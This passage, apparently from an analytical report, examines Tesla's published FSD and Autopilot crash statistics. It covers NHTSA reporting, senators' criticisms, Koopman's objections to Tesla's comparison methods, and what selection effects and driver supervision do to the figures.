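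Late reports make recent months look safer than they were, but they don't distort a long-term total once they arrive. Missing reports would be more serious. Tesla relies on automatically collected data for its published crash rates, so a similar fault could affect those, although there is no suggestion in NHTSA's document that this fault did.

In a letter of 16 June 2026, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal drew on a Reuters investigation to argue that Tesla had promoted FSD with misleading statistics and that NHTSA lacked the data to check them (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They asked NHTSA to require mileage, fleet size, road type, driving conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations and sudden stops.

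They asked why NHTSA lets Tesla "redact all details" of its crashes. This overstates the redactions, since the location, vehicle and speed remain public. Their criticism of the agency is better founded, because its chief counsel rules on confidentiality requests and could refuse them. They also quoted NHTSA's description of the order as an early-warning mechanism and replied that it "confirms the problem". NHTSA is right that the order can alert it to a possible defect, and the critics are right that the data can't show whether FSD is safer than a human driver, which is what Tesla's advertising is about.

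### How Tesla calculates its safety figures

Tesla has published quarterly crash statistics since October 2018, according to Collision Repair Mag. InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts* (2024) notes that for the third quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot, against one per 670,000 miles driven in the United States. Tesla designed Autosteer for highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so comparing Autopilot's crash rate with the rate for all roads has never been fair.

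The newer FSD statistics separate highways from other roads and include figures for manually driven Teslas. In an early 2026 update, Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles on FSD in North America, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

Tesla uses a federal sample to estimate a US average, dividing national mileage by the number of vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed. The federal data doesn't separate highways from other roads in a comparable way, so Tesla splits the average in the proportions it finds among its own manually driven cars. It estimates minor collisions in a similar way. The "US averages" for highways, other roads and minor collisions are therefore partly based on Tesla's own data.

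Philip Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's claims are so flawed that "we can conclude nothing useful" from them. He objects that Tesla compares FSD with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old, so almost any new car should do better. According to Tesla's November 2025 figures, FSD went 8.9 million highway miles between major collisions, 5.9 times as far as the average US vehicle, which went 1.5 million. But manually driven Teslas with modern safety features went 5 million miles, so FSD went only 1.8 times as far as they did. Tesla calls this comparison within its own fleet the most direct one, although its most striking claims use the national average.

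The national comparison also counts different crashes on each side. Tesla's major collisions are mostly those that set off an airbag or similar device, while the federal total includes vehicles whose airbags did not deploy. If only half the vehicles in the federal total had set off an airbag, a fair comparison would cut the 5.9 to about 3. The senators point out that Tesla could have used federal figures for airbag deployments. Tesla replies that the tow-away sample is the closest match in severity and that many crashes never reach the police, which makes the national average look better than it is. The point about unreported crashes is fair, but it probably applies more to minor crashes than to ones that need a tow truck.

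Koopman and the senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. A driver who takes over in a bad situation may crash more than five seconds later, and Tesla would presumably count that as manual driving. But a 30-second window can include crashes that the driver caused well after taking over. Tesla could show how much the choice of window matters by publishing both counts.

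Their other concern is that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. This favours Tesla in a comparison with the national average, which comes from police reports. It matters less in a comparison between FSD and manually driven Teslas, because both would lose data in the same way. It would still bias that comparison if crashes on FSD were more often severe enough to destroy the equipment.

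### FSD against manually driven Teslas

Tesla's best evidence comes from 1.9 billion miles that HW4 cars drove on FSD in North America in 2025. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Comparing by road type matters because 63% of the FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of the manual miles.

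Tesla could not control for weather, traffic or time of day, and describes the results as "observational associations", not proof that FSD caused the difference. Koopman argues that drivers tend to use FSD on easier miles. In an invented example, FSD has 11 crashes per 100 million miles in clear conditions and 110 in poor ones, while manual driving has 10 and 100, so FSD's crash rate is 10% higher in both. But if 98% of FSD miles and 85% of manual miles are in clear conditions, the average is 13 for FSD and 23.5 for manual driving, and FSD appears to have 45% fewer crashes.

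That reversal requires both a strong preference and a large difference in risk, so the example doesn't show that Tesla's whole advantage comes from easier miles. Koopman's verdict is too harsh for this newer comparison, which at least makes it unlikely that supervised FSD is several times more dangerous than manual driving in the conditions where people use it. Comparing the two on the same routes in the same weather would show how much of the advantage remains.

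Two of Tesla's other results are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles on FSD in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. At the North American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, that distance would produce only 0.15 major collisions on average, so a clean record was likely anyway. Tesla also reports 74% to 84% fewer automatic emergency braking events on FSD than in manual driving. But emergency braking in these cars also depends on the cameras. If the cameras miss an obstacle altogether, the brakes may not activate, and the count would not include that failure.

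All these rates measure the driver and the system together, and Tesla itself cites the driver's ability to take over as one reason for the low collision rates. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and drivers correct 99% of these errors. There would then be one crash per 5 million miles, close to Tesla's published figure. If the system improved to one dangerous error every 100,000 miles, but drivers grew less attentive and corrected only 98%, the crash rate would stay the same.
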